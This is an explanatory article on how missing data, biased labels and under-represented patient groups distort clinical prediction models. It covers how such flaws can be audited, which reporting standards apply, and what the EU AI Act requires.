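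Jeanselme and colleagues compared test orders across patient groups among 36,296 adults in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. On their first day, Black patients had an average of 5.2 test orders, compared with 5.9 for other patients. Women had 5.5 and men 6.0. Each group received about 41 different types of test, so a count of missing values would show almost no difference between groups. But with fewer orders, a patient's latest result is likely to be older. The study didn't adjust the order counts for how ill the patients were, so the differences don't show that any group received too little care.

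### How a filled value can hide illness

In this invented example, sick patients have a lactate of 4 and healthy ones a lactate of 1. Group A has 900 patients, of whom 90 are sick, and group B has 100, of whom 60 are sick. The hospital tests everyone in group A but only half of group B, because it has too few interpreters. By chance, 30 of the 50 tested patients in group B are sick, as are 30 of the 50 untested ones.

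The 950 recorded values average 1.4. If the analyst fills the gaps with this mean and the ward flags patients with a lactate above 2.5, the ward misses all 30 untested sick patients. These are half of the sick patients in group B and none of those in group A, yet the ward classifies 97% of all patients correctly. If the analyst instead uses the mean of group B's recorded values, 2.8, the ward flags all 50 untested patients. It then finds the 30 sick ones but also raises 20 false alarms, so accuracy rises only to 98%.

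We can't tell from the recorded lactates whether filling with the group's mean is better than filling with the population mean, because the recorded values would be the same if doctors had skipped 50 patients whom they correctly judged to be healthy. In that case, the group mean would produce 50 false alarms and the population mean would produce no errors.

Jeanselme and colleagues derive the general rule. If $m$ is the true average of a group's missing values, $v$ their variance and $c$ the value that replaces them, then

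$$\text{average squared error} = (m - c)^2 + v$$

Group filling is therefore less accurate whenever $m$ is closer to the population's recorded mean than to the group's. Since $m$ is unknown, we can't tell from the data which method is more accurate.

If the labels are correct, an indicator that marks which values were missing can make up for inaccurate imputation. But a model may not learn to use the indicator well if both patient groups share the model or if its data include too few patients from the smaller group.

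### Equal averages, different results for groups

Jeanselme and colleagues simulated 100,000 patients in a majority group and 1,000 in a minority. The disease raised one measurement in the majority and a different one in the minority. They deleted values of the measurement raised in the minority in three ways, filled the gaps, and trained one logistic regression on both groups together. The table shows the AUROC in the minority.

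| Filling method | Limited access | Guideline for the majority | Doctors' expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population mean | 0.679 | 0.785 | 0.641 |
| Group mean | 0.872 | 0.753 | 0.650 |
| MICE | 0.651 | 0.815 | 0.652 |
| MICE with group membership | 0.795 | 0.804 | 0.630 |
| MICE with group membership and indicators | 0.694 | 0.804 | 0.774 |

In the limited-access column, the AUROC for all patients together was 0.995 or 0.996 with every method, because 99% of the patients belonged to the majority. No method was best in all three columns. Adding indicators helped the minority when gaps depended on doctors' expectations but hurt it when the gaps depended on access.

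The simulation is an extreme case, with a tiny minority whose disease looks completely different. Some of its figures for how accurately missing values were filled in are also doubtful. In the third scenario, every missing value was above 0.5, so filling them with the population mean, which was close to 0, had to give a squared error of at least about 0.25, but the paper reports 0.020 for the minority.

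The test on real data used the same MIMIC-III patients. A logistic regression used 67 laboratory tests to predict death within a week, and the researchers assumed the hospital could give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. The table shows the percentage of patients who died but would not have received priority.

| Patients | Population mean | Group mean | MICE | MICE with group membership |
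|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 27 | 46 | 31 | 34 |
| Not Black | 37 | 35 | 37 | 37 |
| Women | 35 | 33 | 38 | 36 |
| Men | 37 | 39 | 36 | 39 |
| Private insurance | 44 | 60 | 42 | 51 |
| Other insurance | 34 | 31 | 35 | 34 |

Filling in missing values with separate means for Black and other patients, instead of the population mean, left the overall AUROC almost unchanged (0.745 and 0.744). But the model missed 46% of deaths among Black patients, up from 27%. The AUROC among Black patients hardly changed (0.807 and 0.802), so the model still ranked them about equally well against each other. Their scores must have fallen relative to those of other patients, moving some of them below the shared cut-off.

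The fairest imputation method also depended on which groups were compared. MICE that included group membership gave the smallest gap in missed deaths between Black and other patients, the population mean gave the smallest gap between women and men, and plain MICE gave the smallest gap between the two insurance groups. Adding indicators for missing values raised the overall AUROC to about 0.785, but when missing values were filled with group means, the model still missed 46% of deaths among Black patients.

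These differences are less certain than they look. The standard errors for Black patients, about 8 percentage points, suggest that the test set included fewer than 40 Black patients who died, so the increase from 27% to 46% would be about seven people. In an earlier version of the study with the same title (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022), the striking contrast came from adding group membership to MICE, which halved the share of Black patients who got priority and doubled the gap in missed deaths. In the 2023 version, the same change raised missed deaths among Black patients only from 31% to 34%.

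The study therefore gives good reason to compare several filling methods group by group, as Jeanselme and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't show that any one method is harmful in general. A method could easily have the smallest gap in a single small test set by chance, so developers should repeat the comparison on many resamples of the data and confirm the result on other patients.

### Wrong labels in one group

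*Label bias* means that label errors differ systematically between groups. Its effects depend on the size of the affected group and whether the model can distinguish that group from others. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, using a neural network to classify breast tissue in 192,090 mammograms as dense or non-dense.

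The researchers grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly from the images. For comparison, they also divided the images at random into three groups that no network could tell apart. In each experiment, they chose one group and changed the label from "dense" to "not dense" for 30% of its patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories.

They then set the decision threshold so that the model flagged 10% of the images labelled "not dense" in a validation set. The table shows sensitivity in the affected group, measured against the original test labels.

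| Group with wrong labels | No wrong labels | Wrong in training only | Wrong in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm (2.7% of images) | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE (8.3%) | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic (89%) | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

Wrong labels in a small, recognisable group mostly harmed that group. Correct validation labels helped little, because the other images largely determined the threshold. When the wrong labels belonged to a random third, the model couldn't link them to a group, and sensitivity fell about equally in all three.

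The large drop for Hologic came mainly from the threshold. With 30% of the less extreme dense cases relabelled, about 19% of all images labelled "not dense" would really be dense. If the model scores these like other dense images, it can flag only about 52% of them before the measured false-positive rate reaches 10%. This 52% is almost exactly the sensitivity in the table. Setting the threshold with correct validation labels raised sensitivity to 0.898, although the training labels were still wrong.

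A hospital that can correct only some labels should therefore start with those it uses to set the threshold. If a small group is affected, the hospital also has to check that group separately. For Fujifilm images, sensitivity fell, but so did the false-positive rate, from 0.069 to 0.013. This suggests that the model gave lower scores to both positive and negative Fujifilm images, so a separate threshold might recover some of the lost sensitivity.

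Scanner makers are only a stand-in for patient groups. Stanley and colleagues note that networks can recognise self-reported race almost perfectly from chest X-rays but may be much worse at recognising sex from retinal photographs. Label bias by race in X-rays might therefore behave more like the scanner examples.

Biased test labels can also hide the damage. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied models that outline part of an image, such as a skin lesion. They scored the models by dividing the area shared by the predicted and labelled outlines by the total area the two cover together. In photographs of faces, they shrank some of the labelled outlines for women and left those for men unchanged.

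When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, the gap between men and women was 11.4 percentage points on the biased labels but 5.5 on the correct ones. When three quarters were shrunk, the gap narrowed to 10.0 points on the biased labels but grew to 17.0 on the correct ones. A developer with only the biased labels would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

Parikh and colleagues used confident learning to look for label errors that affect patient groups unequally, without needing correct labels. When they shrank half of the women's outlines, the rate of suspected errors rose from 3.1% to 15.0% for women and stayed near 3% for men. When they shrank all of the women's outlines, the signal weakened because the model had learned the error. In photographs of skin lesions with no added errors, the rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin. The outlines for darker skin may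 be less accurate, or the lesions may be harder to outline.

### Corrections for unequal label errors

Deleting labels that look wrong can put the group with more label errors at a disadvantage, because that group loses more of its data. If 10% of labels are wrong in group A and 40% in group B, a perfect filter keeps 90% of group A but only 60% of group B. Tjandra and Wiens (2023), in *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, try to prevent this with a small set of patients whose charts an expert has reviewed. One network learns from these patients to estimate the chance that a recorded label is correct, and a second network learns to predict the disease, with each label weighted by that estimate. The method then divides each group's weights by their average, here 0.9 for group A and 0.6 for group B, so that group B keeps its full influence.

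In tests on intensive care records with deliberately added label errors, the method scored 0.84 for predicting acute respiratory failure, compared with 0.81 for the next-best method. The score combines AUROC with the equality of error rates between White and other patients. The reviewed patients have to represent every group, or the method may learn the wrong pattern of errors.

A group's disease rate can remain too low in the training data even after the group's influence is restored. Suppose 20 of 100 patients in a group are sick, but the records list ten of them as healthy. Even if the first network identifies all ten wrong labels and gives them no weight, the remaining ten sick and 80 healthy patients have a disease rate of 11%, close to the recorded 10% and far from the true 20%. Training also uses the reviewed charts, which may raise the predictions somewhat, but developers should still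 check calibration in each group.

A different approach forces the model to perform equally well in every group, but this can backfire when some labels are wrong. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) considers two otherwise identical groups, only one of which has correct labels. If a random 30% of the labels in the other group are wrong, a perfect model has a measured error rate of 0% in the first group and 30% in the second. Equalising the measured rates would require making the model worse for the first group.

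Parikh and colleagues' results were more mixed. On the face photographs, where half of the women's outlines had been shrunk, standard fairness constraints didn't narrow the true gap. On skin lesions, where half of the darker-skin images had received looser outlines, the constraints reduced the gap from 19.6 points to between 13 and 14, but lowered the average score for all patients by about two points. Parikh and colleagues' own method reduced the gap to 6.7 points and raised the average score by four. It learns each group's outlining style, then outlines every new image in the style of the group with the more trustworthy labels, so its users must first know which group that is.

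Two other methods, Fair-OBNC (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) and GFLC (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025), change suspicious labels in a way that also brings the groups' recorded outcome rates closer together. Both teams tested their method on fraud data. Equal rates are a poor target for most diagnoses, because many diseases really are more common in some groups. If a disease affects 5% of one group and 15% of another, such a method could remove the diagnosis from patients in the second group who have the disease, or add it to patients in the first who don't.

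### Too few patients from one group

A model may perform poorly in a group that was rare in its training data, even if the predictors are complete and the labels are correct. For *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect 14 diseases on chest X-rays. They varied the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. Every training set had 48,568 images, and men and women had the same number of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data and confirmed the pattern with two other networks and a second dataset.

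Models trained on only one sex had a lower AUROC for the other. Even when a quarter of the training images came from the less common sex, the average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced dataset. Models trained half on men and half on women did not perform significantly worse for either sex than models trained only on that sex.

This is good evidence for collecting more images from an under-represented sex, but weaker evidence for balance itself. Because the dataset's size was fixed, increasing a sex's share from 25% to 50% also doubled its number of images, so either change could explain the improvement. The experiment did not test balancing an existing dataset by deleting men's images, which would make the dataset smaller. The experiment also measured only AUROC, so it does not show whether the predicted risks were calibrated for each sex.

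### Underdiagnosis on chest X-rays

The best-known evidence of unequal performance in medical imaging comes from Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained networks on three large datasets totaling 707,626 images, both separately and combined. One label, "no finding", meant that an X-ray showed no disease. The *underdiagnosis rate* is the share of patients with a disease who wrongly get this label. If a hospital used the model to decide whom doctors see first, these patients would have to wait.

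In the dataset that recorded race and insurance, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. One dataset differed, with the highest rates in men and in people over 80. It came from a research hospital that selects its patients, and it included few people over 80.

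*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later found similar gaps in a newer type of model that learns from both images and text. The underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that groups whose disease was missed more often tended to have fewer false alarms. They argue that only selective underdiagnosis fits this pattern, since random errors would raise both rates. But differences in disease prevalence between groups can produce the same pattern, even when the labels are correct and the model is perfectly calibrated.

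Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.85 in each of two patient groups and flags everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Its scores are normally distributed, with the same spread in sick and healthy patients.

| Group | Patients with disease | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 30% | 44% | 9% |
| Older | 70% | 9% | 44% |

The model misses many more sick patients in the younger group because it correctly assigns that group lower risks, so fewer of its patients reach the shared threshold. Prevalence may also matter in the study's real data. Among patients the model classified as healthy, the share who were actually ill tended to be lower for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute this to differences in prevalence, and note that the youngest group included far fewer sick people.

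Prevalence may therefore explain much of the gap by age, but the study doesn't show how much it explains for Black patients or people on Medicaid. The labels are also uncertain. In all three datasets, programs extracted them from radiologists' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that nobody had explored how well such programs perform in different groups. If the radiologists missed more disease in Black patients, the labels would contain the same error, and the true underdiagnosis rate could be higher than the study measured.

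To separate these explanations, researchers would need expert-verified labels for each group. They could then check whether patients with the same predicted risk are equally likely to be ill across groups. If they are, the gap comes from differences in risk and the shared threshold. If disease is more common in one group at the same predicted risk, the model underestimates that group's risk. In either case, a sick young woman misclassified as healthy still has to wait for care, so a hospital may need to lower the threshold even when the model is calibrated.

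### Balancing groups or adding group membership

Developers are often advised to balance the groups in their training data, which can distort predicted risks if the model can't distinguish the groups. This can happen even when balancing, unlike rebalancing by outcome, leaves the disease rate within each group unchanged. Suppose group A makes up 90% of patients, and people with the same predictor values have a risk of 10% in group A and 20% in group B. Without balancing, the model predicts 11% for all of them. With balancing, it predicts 15%, which is closer to the true risk for group B but 50% higher than the true risk for the much larger group A.

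Giving the small group more weight also makes overall estimates less precise. With 9,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B, giving the groups equal total weight makes an estimate of the overall average about as precise as one from 3,600 equally weighted patients. Balancing is therefore most useful when the developer can collect more data, or when disease looks different in the smaller group and a shared model would otherwise mostly fit the larger one. Balancing doesn't correct labels, and giving more weight to a group with biased labels increases the influence of its errors.

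Adding group membership as a predictor would fix the calibration problem in this example, because the model could predict 10% for group A and 20% for group B. It can also help when the same recorded value means different things in different groups, as with oximeter readings in patients with darker skin. But it does harm when the labels are biased. In the earlier example of unequal testing, a model that couldn't distinguish the groups predicted 7% for everyone. With group membership as a predictor, it would predict 6% for group B, further from the true 10%.

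A small group may also have too few cases for a reliable estimate. If only 25 of its patients have a rare outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the group's adjustment runs from about 0.7 to 1.5 times the estimated odds. A simple adjustment also multiplies the odds for everyone in the group by the same factor. If a symptom matters more in one group, the model needs a separate effect for that symptom in that group, which takes even more cases to estimate.

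Developers can instead train one model and use a different decision threshold for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several drawbacks. Thresholds for small groups are uncertain, and the number of thresholds multiplies when developers combine race, sex, age and insurance. People may also describe their race differently at different times. Separate thresholds can't always equalise both missed cases and false alarms, because the model may rank patients better in one group. Equalising both rates could then require deliberately making predictions worse for that group. A hospital mainly worried about missed disease can avoid this by lowering the threshold only for the group with more missed cases and accepting more false alarms there.

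## How can these flaws be checked before a model is used?

A hospital team can look for most of these flaws before staff start using a model. It should first write down which patients the model is for, when it will make its prediction and what staff will do with the result, because these determine which errors matter. The team can then check the predictors, the labels and the model's performance in each patient group. It should check the labels before measuring performance, because wrong labels in the test set distort every performance figure.

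### Why are values missing?

The team can start by calculating the share of missing values for each predictor, separately for each hospital, year and patient group. It should also compare the training data with the hospital's current records. If 60% of the training patients had no lactate result but only 10% of current patients lack one, the pattern of missing values will differ from the one the model was trained on.

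Weberpals, Raman and colleagues, in *A Principled Approach to Characterize and Analyze Partially Observed Confounder Data*, tested three further checks:

1. Compare patients with and without the value. For each of the other variables, divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, and take the median of the results. Weberpals and colleagues treat anything above 0.1 as a meaningful difference.
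2. Train a model to predict from the other data whether the value is missing, and measure its AUROC.
3. Compare how often the outcome occurs in patients with and without the value, before and after adjusting for the other recorded data.

The researchers used real records of people with type 2 diabetes to simulate 600 datasets of 1,000 patients each. The outcome was a heart attack, stroke, admission for heart failure or death. They then deleted 10% to 50% of the values for long-term blood sugar, body mass index or smoking. In the table, a hazard ratio of 1.7 means patients missing the value had the outcome at 1.7 times the rate of patients with it.

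| Why values were missing | Median difference | AUROC for predicting the gap | Hazard ratio | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MAR | 0.20 | 0.59 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| MNAR, depending on age, which the data left out | 0.09 | 0.54 | 1.54 | 1.36 |
| MNAR, depending on the missing value itself | 0.06 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

Under MAR, the recorded data explained the link between missing values and the outcome, so the link disappeared after adjustment. A link remained when the missing values depended on age and the data didn't include age. The checks hardly detected values that were missing because of what they were, such as blood sugar results missing because they are high. Weberpals and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern is difficult to tell from MCAR.

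These patterns will be harder to see in a team's single dataset than in the table, which shows averages over many. If a team runs the second check on 300 patients, 90 of whom lack the value, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so 0.53 could easily be chance. The AUROC also depends on how many values are missing. With only 10% missing, it averaged 0.53 under MAR, so a low figure doesn't rule out MAR.

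The checks can also give conflicting results. Weberpals and colleagues applied them to 13,340 patients who had started taking opioids or anti-inflammatory painkillers. For each of three kidney tests, more than half of the patients had no result. The AUROC for predicting whether a result was missing was 0.61 to 0.62, and the link between missingness and the outcome disappeared after adjustment, so they concluded that the values were MAR. But the median difference between patients with and without results was only about 0.05, which was below their limit of 0.1 and typical of MCAR in the simulation. No combination of these checks can prove MAR, because some MNAR model always fits the same data equally well.

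In that example, 92% of patients missing any of the three kidney results were missing all three. A model could have predicted one gap almost perfectly from the others, so Weberpals and colleagues left the other two tests out of the predictors. A team checking blood tests that doctors order together should do the same.

Weberpals and colleagues designed the checks for studies of treatment effects, where the missingness mechanism helps determine which imputation method is valid. For a prediction model, the third check is probably the most useful. If missingness is still associated with the outcome after adjustment, a missing indicator may improve predictions, but a model that relies on it may fail when testing habits change.

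The team can't determine the missingness mechanism, but it can test how much its assumption about the mechanism matters. *Delta adjustment* does this by adding a fixed amount to every imputed value. The team might raise each imputed lactate by 0.5, then 1, then 2, and see when the list of flagged patients changes noticeably. If only an implausibly large shift changes the list noticeably, the assumption matters little for that predictor.

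### Are the measurements and labels right?

Range checks, unit checks and repeat measurements can reveal some wrong predictor values. Automatic flags can only show which records to check. In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026) flagged any hospital stay with at least 25% of its data missing or an unusually high number of earlier visits, which picked out 203 of 20,203 test records. They stress that a flag doesn't prove a record is wrong, and a patient with many earlier visits may simply be very ill.

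An expert can check labels by re-reading a random sample of charts or images without seeing the recorded label or the model's prediction. If the expert disagrees with 10 of 200 labels, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. Even if the expert agrees with all 200, the true error rate could be as high as 1.8%.

This uncertainty is a bigger problem when the outcome is rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 98 of the 258 positive labels and 40 of the 9,742 negative ones were wrong. A random sample of 200 would include only about five positive labels. The team could instead review 100 positive and 100 negative labels. It would find about 38 errors among the positive labels, which gives a reasonable estimate of their error rate (29% to 48%).

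But the team would probably find no errors among the 100 negative labels. Even then, up to 3.6% of all negative labels could be wrong, which would mean about 350 missed patients. Only 160 patients with the disease are labeled correctly, so the labels could be missing between none and two thirds of all cases. To narrow this range, the team can review more negative charts that contain signs of the disease, such as a prescription for sepsis antibiotics. It must then give those charts less weight when it estimates the overall error rate.

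The second reader can also be wrong, and no reader can find a disease in a chart if no doctor tested for it. The only direct check for selective labels is to test a random sample of patients who would normally go untested, which is expensive and may be hard to justify if the test is invasive.

### Does the model work in every group?

The number of patients with the disease limits how well a team can compare sensitivity between groups. The table shows how many of these patients the team needs for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap between two equal-sized groups.

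| True sensitivity in the two groups | Patients with the disease, per group | All patients, per group, if 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 62 | 3,100 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 | 9,950 |
| 90% and 85% | 686 | 34,300 |

Many hospitals will therefore be unable to detect a gap of ten percentage points in sensitivity between groups for a rare disease, so the absence of a significant difference is weak evidence that the groups' sensitivities are equal. Reporting each group's sensitivity with its confidence interval is more informative.

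Calibration is also hard to check in groups with few deaths. Suppose a model predicts 80 deaths in a group and 100 occur. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths is 1.25, with a confidence interval of about 1.03 to 1.52, so the model probably underestimates the group's risk. If it predicts 20 deaths and 25 occur, the ratio is the same, but the interval is about 0.84 to 1.85, so the difference could be due to chance.

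The team also needs to know whether label errors are equally common in each group. A sample of 200 charts from the whole hospital might include only 20 from a minority group, so the team should draw a separate sample from each group it wants to compare.

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An show how an audit can produce conflicting results. They used the records of people with diabetes at American hospitals to predict readmission within 30 days, and kept each patient's stays together in either the training or the test data. One random forest used simple imputation, and the other also used indicators for missing values and gave more weight to under-represented racial groups.

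The changes reduced the largest difference between racial groups in the share of patients flagged, from 20.6 to 12.4 percentage points. But the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.648 to 0.640, and the groups' error rates became less equal, with the ratio that measures this (1 means equal) falling from 0.44 to 0.29. On a separate set of insurance claims, the same changes increased the difference in the share flagged from 69 to 73 percentage points.

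The reported Brier score also improved from 0.231 to 0.213. However, only 11.2% of the test stays led to a readmission, so predicting 11.2% for everyone would have scored 0.099. Both forests used class weights to balance the outcome, which probably made their predicted risks far too high. An audit should include this comparison with a constant prediction, which takes only a minute.

Finally, the team can run the model on current patients without showing staff the predictions. This can reveal problems that tests on old records miss. For example, a laboratory result may be listed under the time a nurse drew the blood, even though it reached the record two hours later. In a test on old records, the model would then use results that weren't yet available at the time of the prediction. A silent run can't show how staff will respond to the predictions, or whether they will start ordering different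 tests.

### What published studies leave out

Many published studies don't report even basic checks. Dong, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 190 studies that used machine learning and health records to predict outcomes after surgery. Only 114 (60.0%) reported having missing data. Some of the others may have had complete data, but this is unlikely for most studies based on health records.

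Of the 93 studies that imputed values, 45 (48.4%) used a single-variable method, such as the mean, the median or a separate "missing" category. Another 29 used multiple imputation. Dong and colleagues criticise single-variable methods for ignoring relationships between variables. The criticism is fair when the predictors are strongly correlated, but for flexible models and large datasets, the evidence is more favourable to simple methods.

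The review also found that the rarer outcome made up less than 20% of cases in 131 studies, and that more than half of these did nothing to address the imbalance. The review counts this as a weakness, although leaving the data alone is often the better choice. Only 39 of the 190 studies (20.5%) reported calibration, which is more worrying. Most studies that rebalanced their data with SMOTE or similar methods may therefore not have checked whether this distorted their predicted risks.

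The studies were also too small for many comparisons between groups. The median study had 5,757 patients. If 5% had the outcome and the developers held back a fifth of patients for testing, the test set would contain about 58 patients with the outcome, too few to reliably detect even a 20-percentage-point gap in sensitivity between two groups of equal size.

Similar problems appear outside surgery. *Bias in Machine Learning Models in Healthcare* (Oni, Rielage and colleagues, 2026) covers 60 systematic reviews published between January 2022 and June 2025. The most common sources of bias included poor handling of missing data, small samples, poor reporting of calibration, unreliable reference labels and a lack of testing on outside data.

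### What the standards ask for

TRIPOD+AI (2024), one of several recent standards that cover these flaws, is a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. Researchers should report how much data was missing and how they handled it, how they determined the outcome, and how the model performed in important groups. If they rebalanced their data, they must explain why and say whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. They should also explain what users should do when an input is missing or of poor quality. Following the whole checklist does not guarantee that the model is good.

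PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging how well researchers developed and evaluated a model, with 16 questions on development and 18 on evaluation. The questions cover the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers still need expert judgement to answer them, for instance when deciding whether researchers handled missing data appropriately.

The STANDING Together recommendations (2024) focus on bias between groups. Eighteen cover what dataset creators should document, including which groups are missing or poorly represented and any known biases. Under the other 11, people who use the data should identify groups at risk of harm and test the model in each.

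The METRIC framework (2024) lists 15 aspects of data quality for medical AI in five areas: how people made the measurements, how current the data are, whom they represent, how informative they are and how consistent they are. A team can use it as a checklist, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable share of missing values or wrong labels.

There is little evidence that such standards change practice. Dong and colleagues' search ended in June 2023, before any of these four appeared, and most of the studies behind the reviews that Oni and colleagues examined probably predate them too. *TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues, 2020) compared 70 articles from seven leading medical journals, published before and after the original TRIPOD checklist of 2015. Articles reported 74% of the checklist's items on average before its publication and 76% afterwards. Methods improved, with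 more articles measuring calibration and using multiple imputation, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the checklist was the cause.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, some of these checks will become legal duties under Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers the data behind high-risk systems, including many AI medical devices. *Article 10*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires training and test data to suit the system's purpose and adequately represent the people it is for. The data must also be complete and error-free "to the best extent possible". Developers must look for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data and ways to address them, according to the text published by activemind.legal.

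The phrase "to the best extent possible" matters because no hospital has error-free data, but the summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits it. The article sets no numerical limits. "Complete" is a poor target if taken literally, since a developer could meet it by filling every gap with the mean. A documented audit would be better evidence that the developer had taken the duty seriously.

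These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. They will apply to a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients, from 2 December 2027.

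Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A model that a private hospital buys in early 2028 might therefore never have to meet Article 10.

The amendment also makes checks by group easier. To compare ethnic groups, a developer needs data on ethnicity, which European privacy law restricts. The new *Article 4a*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The permission also covers organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, with the same safeguards. It applies before the duties do, so that developers can prepare.

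The EU's rules for medical devices may change again. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that a December 2025 proposal by the European Commission would give the EU's medical device regulations precedence over the AI Act and in effect move the Act's requirements for these devices into those regulations. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

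The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such tests, but the concern is reasonable if the change weakens the data requirements.

The United States has no direct equivalent of Article 10. The FDA reviews AI that counts as a medical device, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions if the doctors can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected and processed their data, how they established the correct labels and how the device performs in different patient groups. Even final FDA guidance isn't legally binding. Taylor reported that in October 2026 the agency listed guidance on AI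 among its priorities for the coming fiscal year.
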